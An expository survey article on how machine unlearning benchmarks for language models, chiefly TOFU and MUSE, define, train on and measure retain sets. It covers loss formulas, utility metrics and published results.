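# Retain sets in machine unlearning benchmarks: how they choose what a model must keep

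## What a retain set is and the three jobs it does

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Early work dealt mostly with models that sort inputs into classes, but recent work deals mostly with large language models, which learn from enormous collections of web text and can reproduce parts of it. Unlearning may be requested when a private person invokes the right to erasure in European data protection law, an author objects to the use of a book, or a developer worries that a model could help someone build a weapon. Deleting the source text after training does not help, because the model's numerical weights already encode what it learned, and training again from scratch for every request costs too much. Most unlearning methods therefore adjust the existing weights with a short further round of training.

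Adjusting a model's weights to remove some knowledge tends to affect other knowledge too, since the same weights serve many facts. Unlearning benchmarks therefore measure both how much of the target knowledge is gone and how much other knowledge survives, and their designers must choose which other knowledge to count. That choice partly determines how much damage unlearning appears to do, and it differs among the best-known benchmarks. TOFU (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses invented authors, MUSE (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses news articles and the Harry Potter books, and WMDP concerns knowledge useful for making weapons.

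### The sets and the models

Suppose a shipyard fine-tunes a language model on its staff records, meaning it trains an existing model further on a small body of text. The yard writes 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of its 50 employees, 1,000 pairs in all. One engineer, Ingrid Dahl, leaves and asks the yard to remove her record from the model.

The forget set $D_f$ consists of the 20 pairs about Dahl. The retain set $D_r$ is, in the textbook definition, the rest of the training data $D$:

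$$D_r = D \setminus D_f$$

In this example, the retain set is the 980 pairs about 49 colleagues. The target model is the yard's current model, which answers questions about Dahl and everyone else. Applying an unlearning method to it produces the unlearned model. To make the retrained model, the yard goes back to the original language model and fine-tunes it on only the 980 pairs, so it is never trained on Dahl's record.

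The retrained model shows what perfect unlearning would look like, and it may still answer some questions about Dahl correctly. If most of the colleagues are engineers, it may well guess that Dahl is one too. An unlearned model that does far worse than this has removed too much, and Lee and colleagues point out that this can itself reveal that the record was once in the training data. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the strict version of the standard. Because training involves chance, the same procedure can produce many different models. Exact unlearning requires the unlearned and retrained models to follow the same probability distribution, so agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough.

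Comparison with a retrained model is usually impractical for a full-scale language model. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that the training data are too large for complete retraining and that outsiders often cannot access them. TOFU and MUSE avoid the problem as the shipyard example does, by fine-tuning a model on a small body of new text, so that retraining means repeating only the fine-tuning.

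### One name for three jobs

Retain data has three separate uses. It can serve as training data during unlearning, to offset the forgetting, and as test data for the unlearned model afterwards. It also defines the retrained model, which is trained on retain data alone.

MUSE uses one retain set for all three jobs. This is simple, but if a model is tested on the same examples it trained on during unlearning, a high score may reflect that training. It is weak evidence that the model kept what it had learned before it saw those examples. TOFU partly separates the jobs. The fictional authors the model must remember serve as training data and define the retrained model, while the test adds questions about real authors and the world.

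Other researchers separate the jobs further. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) targets an author from TOFU but trains on general trivia questions as retain data, then tests on those questions as well as real authors and world facts. *RA$^2$* (2026) trains on Wikipedia passages, and its tests include questions close to the target domain and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic and professional subjects. Results "with a retain set" can therefore mean quite different things in different papers.

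The jobs also differ in how much data they need. *RA$^2$* cut its training passages from 500 to 25, repeating them to keep the number of examples the same. MMLU accuracy fell only from 56.56 to 56.03 percent, though it dipped to 52.85 percent with 250 passages. Scores on tests closer to the target rose in some cases and fell in others. This result covers one method and relies mainly on a general exam. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024), using science questions, concludes that existing methods work poorly when retain data are scarce, and that the data they need most come from the tasks unlearning is most likely to harm. The two results are compatible if a few ordinary passages can preserve general ability while knowledge close to the target needs its own examples.

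Some methods don't use a retain set for training. *SHRED* (Hu and Rostami, 2026) uses only the forget set. It picks out the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a forget text to which the model gave the lowest probability, on the theory that specific memorized content sits there. It unlearns at those positions and uses the more predictable ones as anchors for ordinary language. Hu and Rostami still had to measure what survived, because showing that a method spared the rest of the model requires testing some of it.

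### How retain data enter the training

Ordinary fine-tuning lowers a loss. For a question $x$ with a known answer, the loss $\ell(x,w)$ is the average negative log probability that the model with weights $w$ gives to the tokens of that answer. The loss is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability. $L(S,w)$ is the average loss over a set $S$ of such questions.

Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, pushes the loss on the forget set up instead of down. This is the same as minimizing

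$$L_{\text{GA}} = -L(D_f,w)$$

The formula has no term for the colleagues, and it has no built-in stopping point because the loss has no upper limit. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) analyzed a small classifier and found that the push stays about as strong after the model stops predicting the answer as it was before. In the shipyard, the updates would keep changing weights long after the model had lost Dahl's birthday, and those weights also hold the colleagues' records and the ability to form a sentence. When Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent alone on TOFU, general performance soon fell to zero and the model produced gibberish.

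Gradient difference adds a counterweight:

$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(D_f,w) + L(D_r,w)$$

The second term is a retain loss, which rises when the model gets worse on the colleagues' records. Minimizing the sum therefore favors weights that preserve the model's performance on those records. Many methods multiply the retain loss by a number $\lambda$ that sets its strength.

In practice, the retain loss may use only a fraction of the retain set. Maini and colleagues wanted the compute needed for unlearning to grow with the size of the request, so they drew one random retain example for each forget example. Under that rule, if the yard went through Dahl's 20 pairs five times, it would use at most 100 of its 980 retain pairs. In *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2025) likewise calculated that TOFU's largest request would use at most 2,000 of 3,600 retain examples.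 They found this one-to-one pairing ineffective in their experiments.

A different retain loss compares the model with its former self. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when the two are identical:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = -L(D_f,w) + \frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{s \in D_r}\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i=2}^{|s|} \mathrm{KL}\big(M_{\text{target}}(s_{<i})\,\|\,M_w(s_{<i})\big)$$

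At each position $i$ in a retain text $s$, the target model $M_{\text{target}}$ and the model undergoing unlearning $M_w$ both predict the next token from the preceding text $s_{<i}$. The penalty grows as their predictions differ more. While gradient difference rewards the correct answer about a colleague, the KL version rewards whatever the target model would have predicted, including its mistakes. In this form, from Maini et al., the penalty is largest where $M_w$ gives low probability to tokens that the target model gave high probability. Zhang et al. reverse the divergence, which mainly penalizes $M_w$ for predicting tokens that the target model found unlikely. Both forms require running the target model alongside $M_w$, which adds time to each update. Lee et al. measured 4.14 seconds per update for gradient ascent alone, 6.05 with the ordinary retain loss and 7.58 with the KL loss.

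Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO), which changes the forget term. It treats each answer in the forget set as a rejected response and lowers its probability relative to the target model. The updates weaken as that probability falls, so the model approaches collapse far more slowly than under gradient ascent.

NPO still benefits from a retain loss. Xu and colleagues point to a test on TOFU in which increasing the weight of the retain loss at first improved both forgetting and general performance, but increasing it further made forgetting worse. The two aims therefore do not conflict at every setting, and a comparison between methods depends partly on the $\lambda$ chosen for each.

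### Four kinds of retained knowledge

The 980 pairs about colleagues differ in how they relate to Dahl, and the model also knows much that they don't cover. Four kinds of retained knowledge recur in the literature under various names. The names in the last column come from Bushipaka and colleagues, Chang and Lee (2025) in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, and the survey by Qiu and colleagues.

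| Kind | A question that should keep its answer | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Directly linked | Which workshop does Per Moen run? (Dahl's record names Moen as her manager.) | Direct neighbor, entity neighbor |
| Similar but unlinked | What did Kari Lund study? (Lund is another engineer; neither record mentions the other.) | Indirect neighbor, domain neighbor |
| Similar only in question form | When was Frédéric Chopin born? (The forget set asks when Dahl was born.) | Syntactically similar neighbor |
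| General | Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis? | General-knowledge set, world set |

Moen, Lund and Chopin all belong to the neighbor set, the part of the retain set that resembles the forget set or is linked to it. The categories overlap, since "When was Per Moen born?" concerns a linked person and also has the same form as a forget question. Researchers disagree about which kind of neighbor unlearning harms most.

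Each category needs a working rule that determines what gets protected. *Opt-Out* (2024) picks neighbors for real people from Wikipedia and requires that the two pages link to each other and both describe people. Chang and Lee adopt a similar rule. Bushipaka and colleagues object, citing Benedetto Varchi, a historian born in Florence. Varchi's page links to Florence but Florence's does not link back, so a two-way rule excludes the city. Yet a model that unlearns Varchi's birthplace should still place Florence in Italy, which is the sort of knowledge the unlearning might disturb.

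Question form is easier to pin down. Chang and Lee mask the names, dates and organizations in two questions, count the single edits that turn one into the other (the Levenshtein distance), and compute

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer question}}$$

With the names masked, the birthday questions about Dahl and Chopin are identical and score 1, although the two people have nothing to do with each other.

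### Why the retain side is harder to specify

The yard can print the forget set on a page or two. It can print the other 980 pairs as well, but those cover only what the yard itself added. The model came with knowledge of chemistry, Portuguese and the rules of chess, which the yard also wants to keep. The definition $D \setminus D_f$ still applies in principle to a model's whole training history, but nobody can go through the result item by item, and the developers of many leading models have never published $D$. Training and testing therefore both use samples. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) defines the retain dataset as one that "approximates" the knowledge to preserve. The samples are small, ranging from 150 to 3,800 examples in the retain sets that *CURaTE* (2026) lists as needed by methods for training on four benchmarks.

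Maini and colleagues write that finding an exact retain set is "just as difficult" as finding a forget set. They have a point for requests outside a benchmark. Dahl may also appear in a local newspaper, a conference program and a colleague's record, and a forget set that misses those pages is incomplete. But a tester checking the forgetting at least knows whom to ask about, while damage to retained knowledge could turn up anywhere.

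Some facts also don't clearly belong in either set. Per Moen's record may state that he managed Ingrid Dahl. If that sentence stays, the model keeps a fact about Dahl, but removing it leaves Moen's record incomplete. Qiu and colleagues raise the same difficulty for the Harry Potter books, where it is unclear whether a request to remove the novels also covers wikis and blogs about them. Someone has to draw the boundary between what to forget and what to retain before any measurement begins, and under a different boundary some results counted as successes would count as failures.

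Researchers test for damage where they expect it, combining neighbor sets with a broad exam such as MMLU. Neighbor sets rest on the assumption, stated by Chang and Lee, that unlearning is more likely to harm knowledge similar to the forget set. The assumption is reasonable, but it means that neighbor sets can reveal damage only in areas chosen in advance. Xu and colleagues cite work in which probes that adapt to the model found gaps in its knowledge that a fixed set of retain questions could miss.

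## TOFU: other invented authors, real authors and world facts

TOFU simulates the case of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and asks a company to remove them from its model. With a real person, nobody can be sure how many training documents mention them. Maini and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 describe 200 fictional authors, then fine-tuned smaller models on the text. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) lists TOFU among the most widely used benchmarks for unlearning in language models.

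### The 200 authors

Each author has 20 question-and-answer pairs, for a total of 4,000. The prompt to GPT-4 fixed an author's birthplace, gender, birth year, genre and parents' occupations, and GPT-4 supplied the rest. One pair gives Carmen Montenegro's genre as historical fiction, and another gives the occupations of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's parents as florist and game developer.

Maini and colleagues fixed the attributes after a trial with 50 invented authors and a looser prompt. Most of those authors were born in the 1970s, with 1975 by far the most common year, and their book titles repeatedly used the words "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". The researchers wanted to keep such GPT-4 patterns out of the data. Varying the attributes also gives any two authors less in common, which affects the retain set.

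A TOFU request covers 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1, 5 or 10 percent of the data. The forget set then has 40, 200 or 400 pairs, and the retain set has the other 3,960, 3,800 or 3,600.

A statistical test of forgetting compares how likely the unlearned and retrained models rate true and false answers about the forgotten authors. The unlearned model does well if the test detects no difference between the two. Maini and colleagues point out that a model that has collapsed into gibberish may also pass, because it may assign equally low probabilities to true and false answers. The test of retained knowledge therefore also helps show whether the forgetting score is meaningful.

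### Three retained groups

The questions about retained knowledge come in three groups, which Maini and colleagues call a "gradient of relevance". The counts below are from *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025).

| Group | Test questions | Where the model learned the answers | Available for training during unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained invented authors | 400 | The fine-tuning run that also taught the forget set | Yes |
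| Real authors | 100 | Original training | No |
| World facts | 117 | Original training | No |

The retained authors are meant to be closest to the forget set, and they differ from the forgotten authors only in that the benchmark did not select them for forgetting. The questions about real authors cover the same subject but were not part of the fine-tuning data. The world facts questions test general knowledge.

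### Nine numbers in one score

TOFU applies three metrics to each group. ROUGE measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears, in the same order, in the model's answer. The other two use the probabilities that the model assigns to supplied answers.

For a retained author, the probability score is $P(a|q)^{1/|a|}$, where $a$ is the correct answer to question $q$ and $|a|$ is its length in tokens. The exponent stops long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. For real authors and world facts, the score is the correct answer's share of the probability among several choices:

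$$\frac{P(a_1|q)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(a_i|q)}$$

The two versions of the probability score are on different scales, so a score of 0.5 for real authors does not show the same level of knowledge as a score of 0.5 for invented authors.

The truth ratio compares false answers with a true answer in new words, in case the model has merely memorized a phrasing. GPT-4 paraphrased the correct answer as $\tilde a$ and wrote a set $A$ of five false answers on the same pattern, such as one that makes Montenegro a writer of romance. The ratio is

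$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a\in A}P(\hat a|q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a|q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

and the score is $\max(0,1-R)$. If the false answers average 0.15 and the paraphrase gets 0.60, $R$ is 0.25 and the score is 0.75.

Three metrics on three groups give nine scores $s_1,\dots,s_9$. TOFU's model utility is their harmonic mean:

$$U=\frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9}1/s_i}$$

Suppose all nine scores are 0.8, so utility is also 0.8. If unlearning cuts the three scores for retained authors to 0.4 and leaves the other six unchanged, utility falls to $9/(6/0.8+3/0.4)=0.60$, while an ordinary average would be 0.67. If the three scores fall to 0.1 instead, utility is 0.24 and the ordinary average is 0.57. A single score of zero makes utility zero. Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because they did not want a very low score to be averaged out.

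The formula also treats all nine scores alike, so a utility of 0.60 could equally result from world facts dropping to 0.4 while retained authors stayed at 0.8. Utility is most sensitive to the lowest scores, because the effect of a small change in a score is proportional to $1/s_i^2$. A small change at 0.4 counts four times as much as the same change at 0.8.

### Damage by group in 2024

In the best-known result from the original experiments, Maini and colleagues tried to make Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, forget ten invented authors. They used gradient difference, which adds a retain loss to gradient ascent. ROUGE scores fell more on material closer to the forgotten authors. They dropped sharply for both the forgotten and the retained authors, less for real authors, and hardly at all for world facts.

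Maini and colleagues attribute this to entanglement between facts that share weights. They also report that ROUGE scores for real authors fell, although the probability of the correct answers did not. The model apparently still had those facts but no longer produced them in its answers.

The ordering does not appear in every run. In some runs, all the curves fell together until the model wrote gibberish, so there was no order to observe. None of the four baseline methods did well. Utility dropped heavily when the model had to forget ten or twenty authors. When it had to forget two, utility looked stable, but the statistical test still distinguished the unlearned model from the retrained one.

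### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods do better on the combined score than those early baselines. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) gave eight methods 27 tuning trials each and reported utility, including a measure of fluency, relative to the target model. Gradient difference reached 0.79, negative preference optimization (NPO) reached 0.99, and SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO that does not need the target model for comparison, reached 1.00. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that UNLEARN, another method, stayed close to 1.0 for all three sizes of request.

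The scores for each group are less reassuring. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *EvoMU*, had a small language model propose loss functions as code, trained a model with each one and kept the best to modify further. They compared the result with older methods on the ten-author request, using the chat version of Llama-2-7B. The first three columns show ROUGE scores.

| Method | Retained authors | Real authors | World facts | Model utility |
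|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Gradient difference | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| EvoMU | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

Gradient difference shows the same order as in 2024. NPO and SimNPO barely affect real authors and world facts, so nearly all their damage is to the retained authors.

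The damage is also worse than a ROUGE of 0.47 suggests, because a model can score well above zero without knowing the fact in question, for instance by repeating the author's name and the wording of the question. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU questions before it had seen any of the invented authors. In Batorski and Swoboda's experiment, the retrained model scored 0.39 on the ten authors missing from its training. If 0.39 represents no knowledge and 0.98 full knowledge, gradient difference removed about 95 percent of the knowledge about the retained authors that ROUGE could detect, NPO 86 percent, SimNPO 75 percent and EvoMU 14 percent. These figures are rough, because the 0.39 baseline comes from different authors, but they show much more damage than the utility column does.

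"I don't know" training teaches the model to prefer a refusal to the true answer. It lowered the probability of correct answers about retained authors only from 0.99 to 0.86, while NPO lowered it to 0.51. A low ROUGE score can therefore come from refusals that spread to people the model should still answer questions about, as well as from lost knowledge, and either would hurt users.

Utility moves so little because the rule above gives more weight to changes in low scores. Before unlearning, ROUGE for retained authors was 0.98 and the probability score for real authors was only 0.44, so a small change in the real-author score counts about five times as much as the same change in ROUGE. If NPO had changed only ROUGE and probability for the retained authors, utility would have fallen only from 0.62 to 0.55, even with most of the detectable knowledge gone. The probability scores for real authors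 and world facts also rose to 0.50, which recovered some of the loss.

*UCD* (2025) shows the same thing with a larger model and twenty authors to forget. Under gradient difference, ROUGE on world facts fell from 0.93 to 0.86 while probability rose from 0.43 to 0.56. Unlearning is unlikely to have taught the model new facts. It probably changed how the model spreads its confidence over the answer choices, which counts as an improvement in the utility score.

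Results on a different metric confirm that the combined score can miss damage close to the forget set. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured extraction strength, which is high when a model needs only a short piece of an answer to complete the rest exactly. They tested a version of gradient ascent that gives less weight to tokens the model already finds unlikely, together with a KL retain loss. On the ten-author request, utility rose slightly, from 0.635 to 0.644, but extraction strength on non-targeted data fell from 0.83 to 0.47. The fall was smaller for rephrased answers, from 0.53 to 0.40, so part of the loss was in exact wording rather than facts.

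This weakness stems from the purpose of the utility score. Maini and colleagues wanted it, among other things, to be high for a pretrained model that has never seen the TOFU data, and such a model knows nothing about any retained author. The score can therefore check general ability, but it cannot strictly test whether a model still knows the 190 invented authors it was meant to keep.

EvoMU's own result, 0.65, is the exception in the table. Its search tried 65 candidate losses in a run and ranked them by an equal mix of utility and forgetting, measured with the benchmark's own evaluation. Some of its lead over the target model and the retrained model, both at 0.62, may come from that selection. The ROUGE of 0.90 for retained authors is better evidence that the method preserved the model's knowledge of them.

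Figures from different papers are hard to compare. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports "model utility", as TOFU does, but calculates it from six metrics per group instead of three.

### Close in form, not in content

The three groups differ in at least three respects, although the name "gradient of relevance" suggests only one, their distance from the forget set. The questions about retained authors are the same kind as those about forgotten authors, the model learned about both in the same training run, and the unlearning method may train on the retained authors again. Real authors share only the general subject with the forgotten ones. When unlearning harms performance on retained authors most, the scores alone do not show which of these differences is responsible.

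The comparison between real authors and world facts is cleaner, because the model learned both before fine-tuning and the retain loss covers neither. In the ten-author test, gradient difference damaged knowledge of real authors much more than knowledge of world facts (0.59 against 0.88), which fits the idea that unlearning does more damage to subjects similar to the forgotten material. Under NPO, however, the two groups scored about the same, so similarity of subject seems to matter only for some methods.

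There is also evidence that training history matters apart from content. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, studied grokking, in which a model that has long since fitted its training data suddenly begins to generalize well. They ran the same unlearning methods from checkpoints before and after that change, on image classifiers and on a language model with TOFU-style data. With the same data to forget and retain, the methods forgot more efficiently and harmed retained data less when they started from the later checkpoint. The updates for the forget and retain sets also interfered less with each other. Liang and Li varied the length of training but did not compare fine-tuning with original training, so their work cannot explain TOFU's gradient by itself.

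The invented authors share few facts. GPT-4 wrote each one from a separate list of attributes, and nothing in the prompt makes one author the teacher, rival or spouse of another. Two of them may share a genre or a country, but forgetting the first should not require the model to change anything it knows about the second. In the shipyard example, a test like this would include Kari Lund, the engineer the forgotten record never mentions, but not Per Moen, the manager it names. Dorna and colleagues describe a successor, PISTOL, that adds relationships between the entities, and other researchers have built questions on TOFU that combine a forgotten fact with a retained one.

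*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) reports an experiment that gives an idea of what TOFU cannot detect. The researchers trained a model on 1,024 fictitious people, each with one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors, then tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 people but keep their majors. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes the model's internal representation of forget texts toward a random vector, removed the occupations but also reduced accuracy on the majors from 99 to 19 percent, where guessing would give 12.5. The paper's proposed method, PINT, weakens the link between the model's internal state and the particular next words to be forgotten. It kept accuracy on the majors at 97 percent.

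TOFU puts everything about a forgotten author in the forget set. It therefore doesn't penalize a method for blanking out everything about that author, and the failure that separated RMU from PINT would count as success.

### Training on the retained authors

TOFU also gives every method the exact retain set. Maini and colleagues defend this by arguing that methods needed to improve even with that help. Because such a set would be hard to find in practice, they suggest that a later version of the benchmark could forbid methods from using the original set.

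Giving a method the retain data matters because TOFU tests it on the same retained authors it trains on. When Shkabrii and colleagues tried about 2,400 configurations of seven methods across eight benchmark settings, NPO and UNDIAL ended with higher utility on TOFU than the target model had before unlearning. Removing an author should not improve a model's memory of the others. They attribute the gain to fine-tuning on retain answers that are also part of the utility test, and their summary scores cap utility at 100 percent of the original level. For the occupations and majors, they avoided part of the problem by testing with paraphrased questions that the model had not seen in training.

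The size of the effect depends on how much retain data a method uses. Under TOFU's one-to-one pairing, a ten-author request would involve no extra training on most of the tested pairs, but the share that is trained on grows with a larger forget set or more passes.

Unlearning can damage answers about real authors more than answers about the retained invented authors, even though the retained authors should be closer to the forget set. Batorski and Swoboda also ran the twenty-author request on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. With "I don't know" training, ROUGE fell from 0.80 to 0.41 for real authors but only from 0.79 to 0.62 for retained authors. UNDIAL lowered the scores to 0.50 and 0.56 respectively. A plausible reason is that the retain loss repaired knowledge of the invented authors during unlearning and did nothing for the real ones. If so, the score for retained authors measures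 damage after repair, and the score for real authors is closer to what would happen to knowledge that no one thought to put in a retain set.

In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning on TOFU with a sequence of removal requests, using one fixed sample of the original training data as the retain set throughout. They argue, citing earlier work, that retain data alone cannot stop utility from eroding over successive requests, because each update can push the model further along directions that earlier updates had already damaged. They therefore blocked updates in the directions used for earlier removals, and the unlearning methods they tested preserved more utility with this restriction than without it. The standard TOFU test makes only one request, so it does not measure this cumulative loss of utility.

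## MUSE: other news articles and a fan encyclopedia of the same books

TOFU's retained authors resemble the forgotten ones in form but share few facts with them. MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) uses real text, in which the same fact can appear in both the forget set and the retain set. Its two corpora are News, where the model must forget some BBC articles and keep others, and Books, where it must forget Harry Potter novels and keep the pages of a fan encyclopedia about them.

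### A random split and a same-subject split

MUSE randomly divides BBC articles published after August 2023 into a forget set, a retain set and a holdout set. The model never trains on the holdout set, which is used in a privacy test to check whether the unlearned model treats forgotten text like text it has never seen.

For Books, MUSE separates the forget and retain sets by type of text. The forget set contains Harry Potter novels, four of the seven according to Shkabrii and colleagues, and the retain set contains pages from the Harry Potter FanWiki. The holdout set is more text from the novels.

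| | News | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | BBC articles, 0.8 million tokens | Novels, 1.1 million |
| Retain set for testing | Other BBC articles, 1.6 million | Wiki pages, 0.5 million |
| Retain set for the retain loss | Other BBC articles, 1.6 million | Wiki pages, 0.2 million |
| Original model | Llama-2-7B | ICLM-7B |

The forget set sizes come from the paper's table of examples. The paper's comparison with TOFU lists the Books forget set at 3.3 million tokens, the same size as an enlarged News set that Lee and colleagues built for a separate test.

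Because MUSE splits its news articles at random, a retained article may follow up a story from a forgotten one or share only its publisher, and MUSE does not record which. In Books, every retained page is about the same fictional world as the forgotten novels, but encyclopedia entries read quite differently from novels. The retained text is therefore closer to the forgotten text in content than in form, roughly the reverse of TOFU.

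### Utility and the stopping rule

MUSE measures utility only on the retain set. It has no general-knowledge set, so a model could lose its ability to do arithmetic without lowering its score. But good results on world facts cannot hide damage to knowledge close to the forget set, as they can in TOFU.

To write the questions, Lee and colleagues cut the text into excerpts of 2,048 tokens. They gave GPT-4 one excerpt at a time and asked for a question with a short answer copied word for word from it. The utility score is the average overlap between the model's answers and these reference answers, measured with a version of ROUGE:

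$$\text{utility}=\frac{100}{|Q_r|}\sum_{(q,a)\in Q_r}\frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(M(q),a)}{|M(q)|+|a|}$$

Here $Q_r$ is the set of retain questions, $M(q)$ is the model's answer to question $q$, and $a$ is the reference answer. LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both answers, with gaps allowed, and vertical bars around an answer give its length in words. The same formula applied to questions about the forget set gives the knowledge score for forgetting. MUSE scores wording separately by giving the model the start of a passage from the forget set and comparing its continuation with the original.

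As in TOFU, wrong answers can earn some credit. One News question asks who will moderate a Twitter event featuring "Mr DeSantis", and the reference answer is "tech entrepreneur David Sacks". A model that answered "entrepreneur Elon Musk" would score $2\times 1/(3+4)=0.29$ for the shared word "entrepreneur".

Reference answers can also be wrong. The paper's own example of a Books retain question asks for the spell used to open things and gives "Portuguese" as the answer. GPT-4 apparently took this from a wiki entry saying that a spell's name is Portuguese for "open". A model that named the spell correctly would score zero on this question. One example does not show how common such errors are, but each error affects the score more in a small test, and Shkabrii and colleagues count only 100 questions per set.

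The paper's definitions include only one retain set, but its appendix describes the second one listed in the table above, which is used only for retain losses and shares no text with the first. This separation avoids TOFU's overlap between training and test data.

The tested retain set still influences training through the stopping rule. Lee and colleagues ran gradient ascent, NPO and their variants for up to ten epochs, or passes through the data. They stopped at the first epoch in which utility fell below the retrained model's, and otherwise used the tenth. The rule doesn't measure forgetting, so if the retained knowledge is fragile, training stops early whether or not the model has forgotten the target. If the retained knowledge were harder to damage, the same method would train for longer and forget more. The rule also selects the first model that fails the threshold rather than the last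 one that passes it, so the reported utility looks worse than the method's best compromise.

The threshold leaves little room for loss. On News, the target model scores 55.2 before unlearning and the retrained model scores 55.0. On Books, the scores are 66.9 and 74.5, so the target model is below the threshold before unlearning begins. The retrained model may do better because it was trained only on the wiki, or the gap may be partly chance, since the 95 percent intervals overlap (59.6 to 73.8 for the target model and 68.4 to 80.0 for the retrained model). *RA²* lists a score of 69.1 for the retrained Books model, which would make the gap much smaller.

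Under the rule, any method that lowers utility on Books should stop after one epoch. Four methods have a published stopping point of one epoch, but gradient ascent with a KL retain loss ran for five epochs, and NPO with the same loss ran for four. If the rule was applied as written, both must have first raised utility to 74.5 or more and held it there for several epochs.

### The 2024 results

The table shows question-answering scores from Lee and colleagues. The "ordinary" retain loss is gradient descent on retain text.

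| Model | News: forget questions | News: utility | Books: forget questions | Books: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 63.9 | 55.2 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained model | 33.1 | 55.0 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| with ordinary retain loss | 31.0 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| with KL retain loss | 50.2 | 44.8 | 21.9 | 37.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| with ordinary retain loss | 54.6 | 40.5 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
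| with KL retain loss | 49.0 | 45.4 | 25.0 | 44.6 |

Within one epoch, gradient ascent and NPO without a retain loss both destroyed the model's ability to answer anything. With the ordinary retain loss, NPO kept a utility of 40.5 on News and 22.8 on Books, or 73 and 34 percent of the target model's. Gradient ascent with either retain loss, and NPO with the KL retain loss, also lost more utility on Books than on News.

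The two experiments cannot establish that forgetting does more damage when the retained material covers the same subject, because they differ in nearly everything else, including the original model, the kind of text, and the size of both sets. News has eight times as much text for the retain loss. NPO with the ordinary retain loss ran for ten epochs on News and only one on Books. The Books models also forgot more in every pair, which may explain some of the extra damage. To isolate the effect of subject overlap, researchers would need to remove the same novels from the same model, then test it on both the wiki and less closely related text.

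The result reverses among models that forgot about as much as the retrained model. On News, gradient ascent with the ordinary retain loss scored 31.0 on the forget questions, close to the retrained model's 33.1, and kept 49 percent of the target model's utility. On Books, NPO with the KL loss scored 25.0, against 28.9 for the retrained model, and kept 67 percent. This comparison is weak evidence because the methods differ and were tested on few questions.

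Lee and colleagues measure losses against the retrained model rather than the target model, which makes the losses look larger on Books. Their task vector method trains the model further on the forget text and then subtracts the resulting change from its weights. They list a 13.1 percent loss of utility for this method on Books, but its score of 64.7 is 3 percent below the target model's.

MUSE also enlarged the News forget set in steps from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens and, in a separate test, split the enlarged set into four successive unlearning requests. Utility tended to fall as the set grew and as the requests accumulated.

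### Why the retrained model can answer forget questions

The retrained models still score about half as much on the forget questions as the target models do. Part of this score comes from the credit ROUGE gives for a few matching words, and part may come from the models' original training. Llama-2 is older than the News articles, but articles repeat older facts. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about when the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland. ICLM-7B was not trained on the Harry Potter novels, according to Lee and colleagues, but its web training data very likely included text about them.

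The retain set can also contain facts the model is meant to forget. A wiki page may state what happens in a novel, and a BBC article in each set may report the same appointment. To measure this overlap, Jiang and colleagues used a program that extracts three-part facts from text, such as "Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School", and looked for facts that appeared in identical form in both the forget set and the retain set.

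| | News | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the forget set | 24,763 | 41,123 |
| Share also found in the retain set | 31.7% | 33.7% |
| Forget-set facts matched to MUSE's questions | 193 | 2,922 |
| Matched facts left after removing shared ones | 102 | 473 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that many of MUSE's forget questions test knowledge the model should keep, but their figures support a weaker claim because they counted a fact as covered if its two entities matched those in a question, whatever the question asked about them. On Books, this gives about 29 facts per question, presumably because the main characters appear together in so many facts. The fall from 2,922 to 473 therefore does not mean that 84 percent of the questions can be answered from the wiki. The extraction was also unreliable, with only 76 percent of the News facts and 61 percent of the Books facts found accurate in a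 manual check of 100 passages from each corpus.

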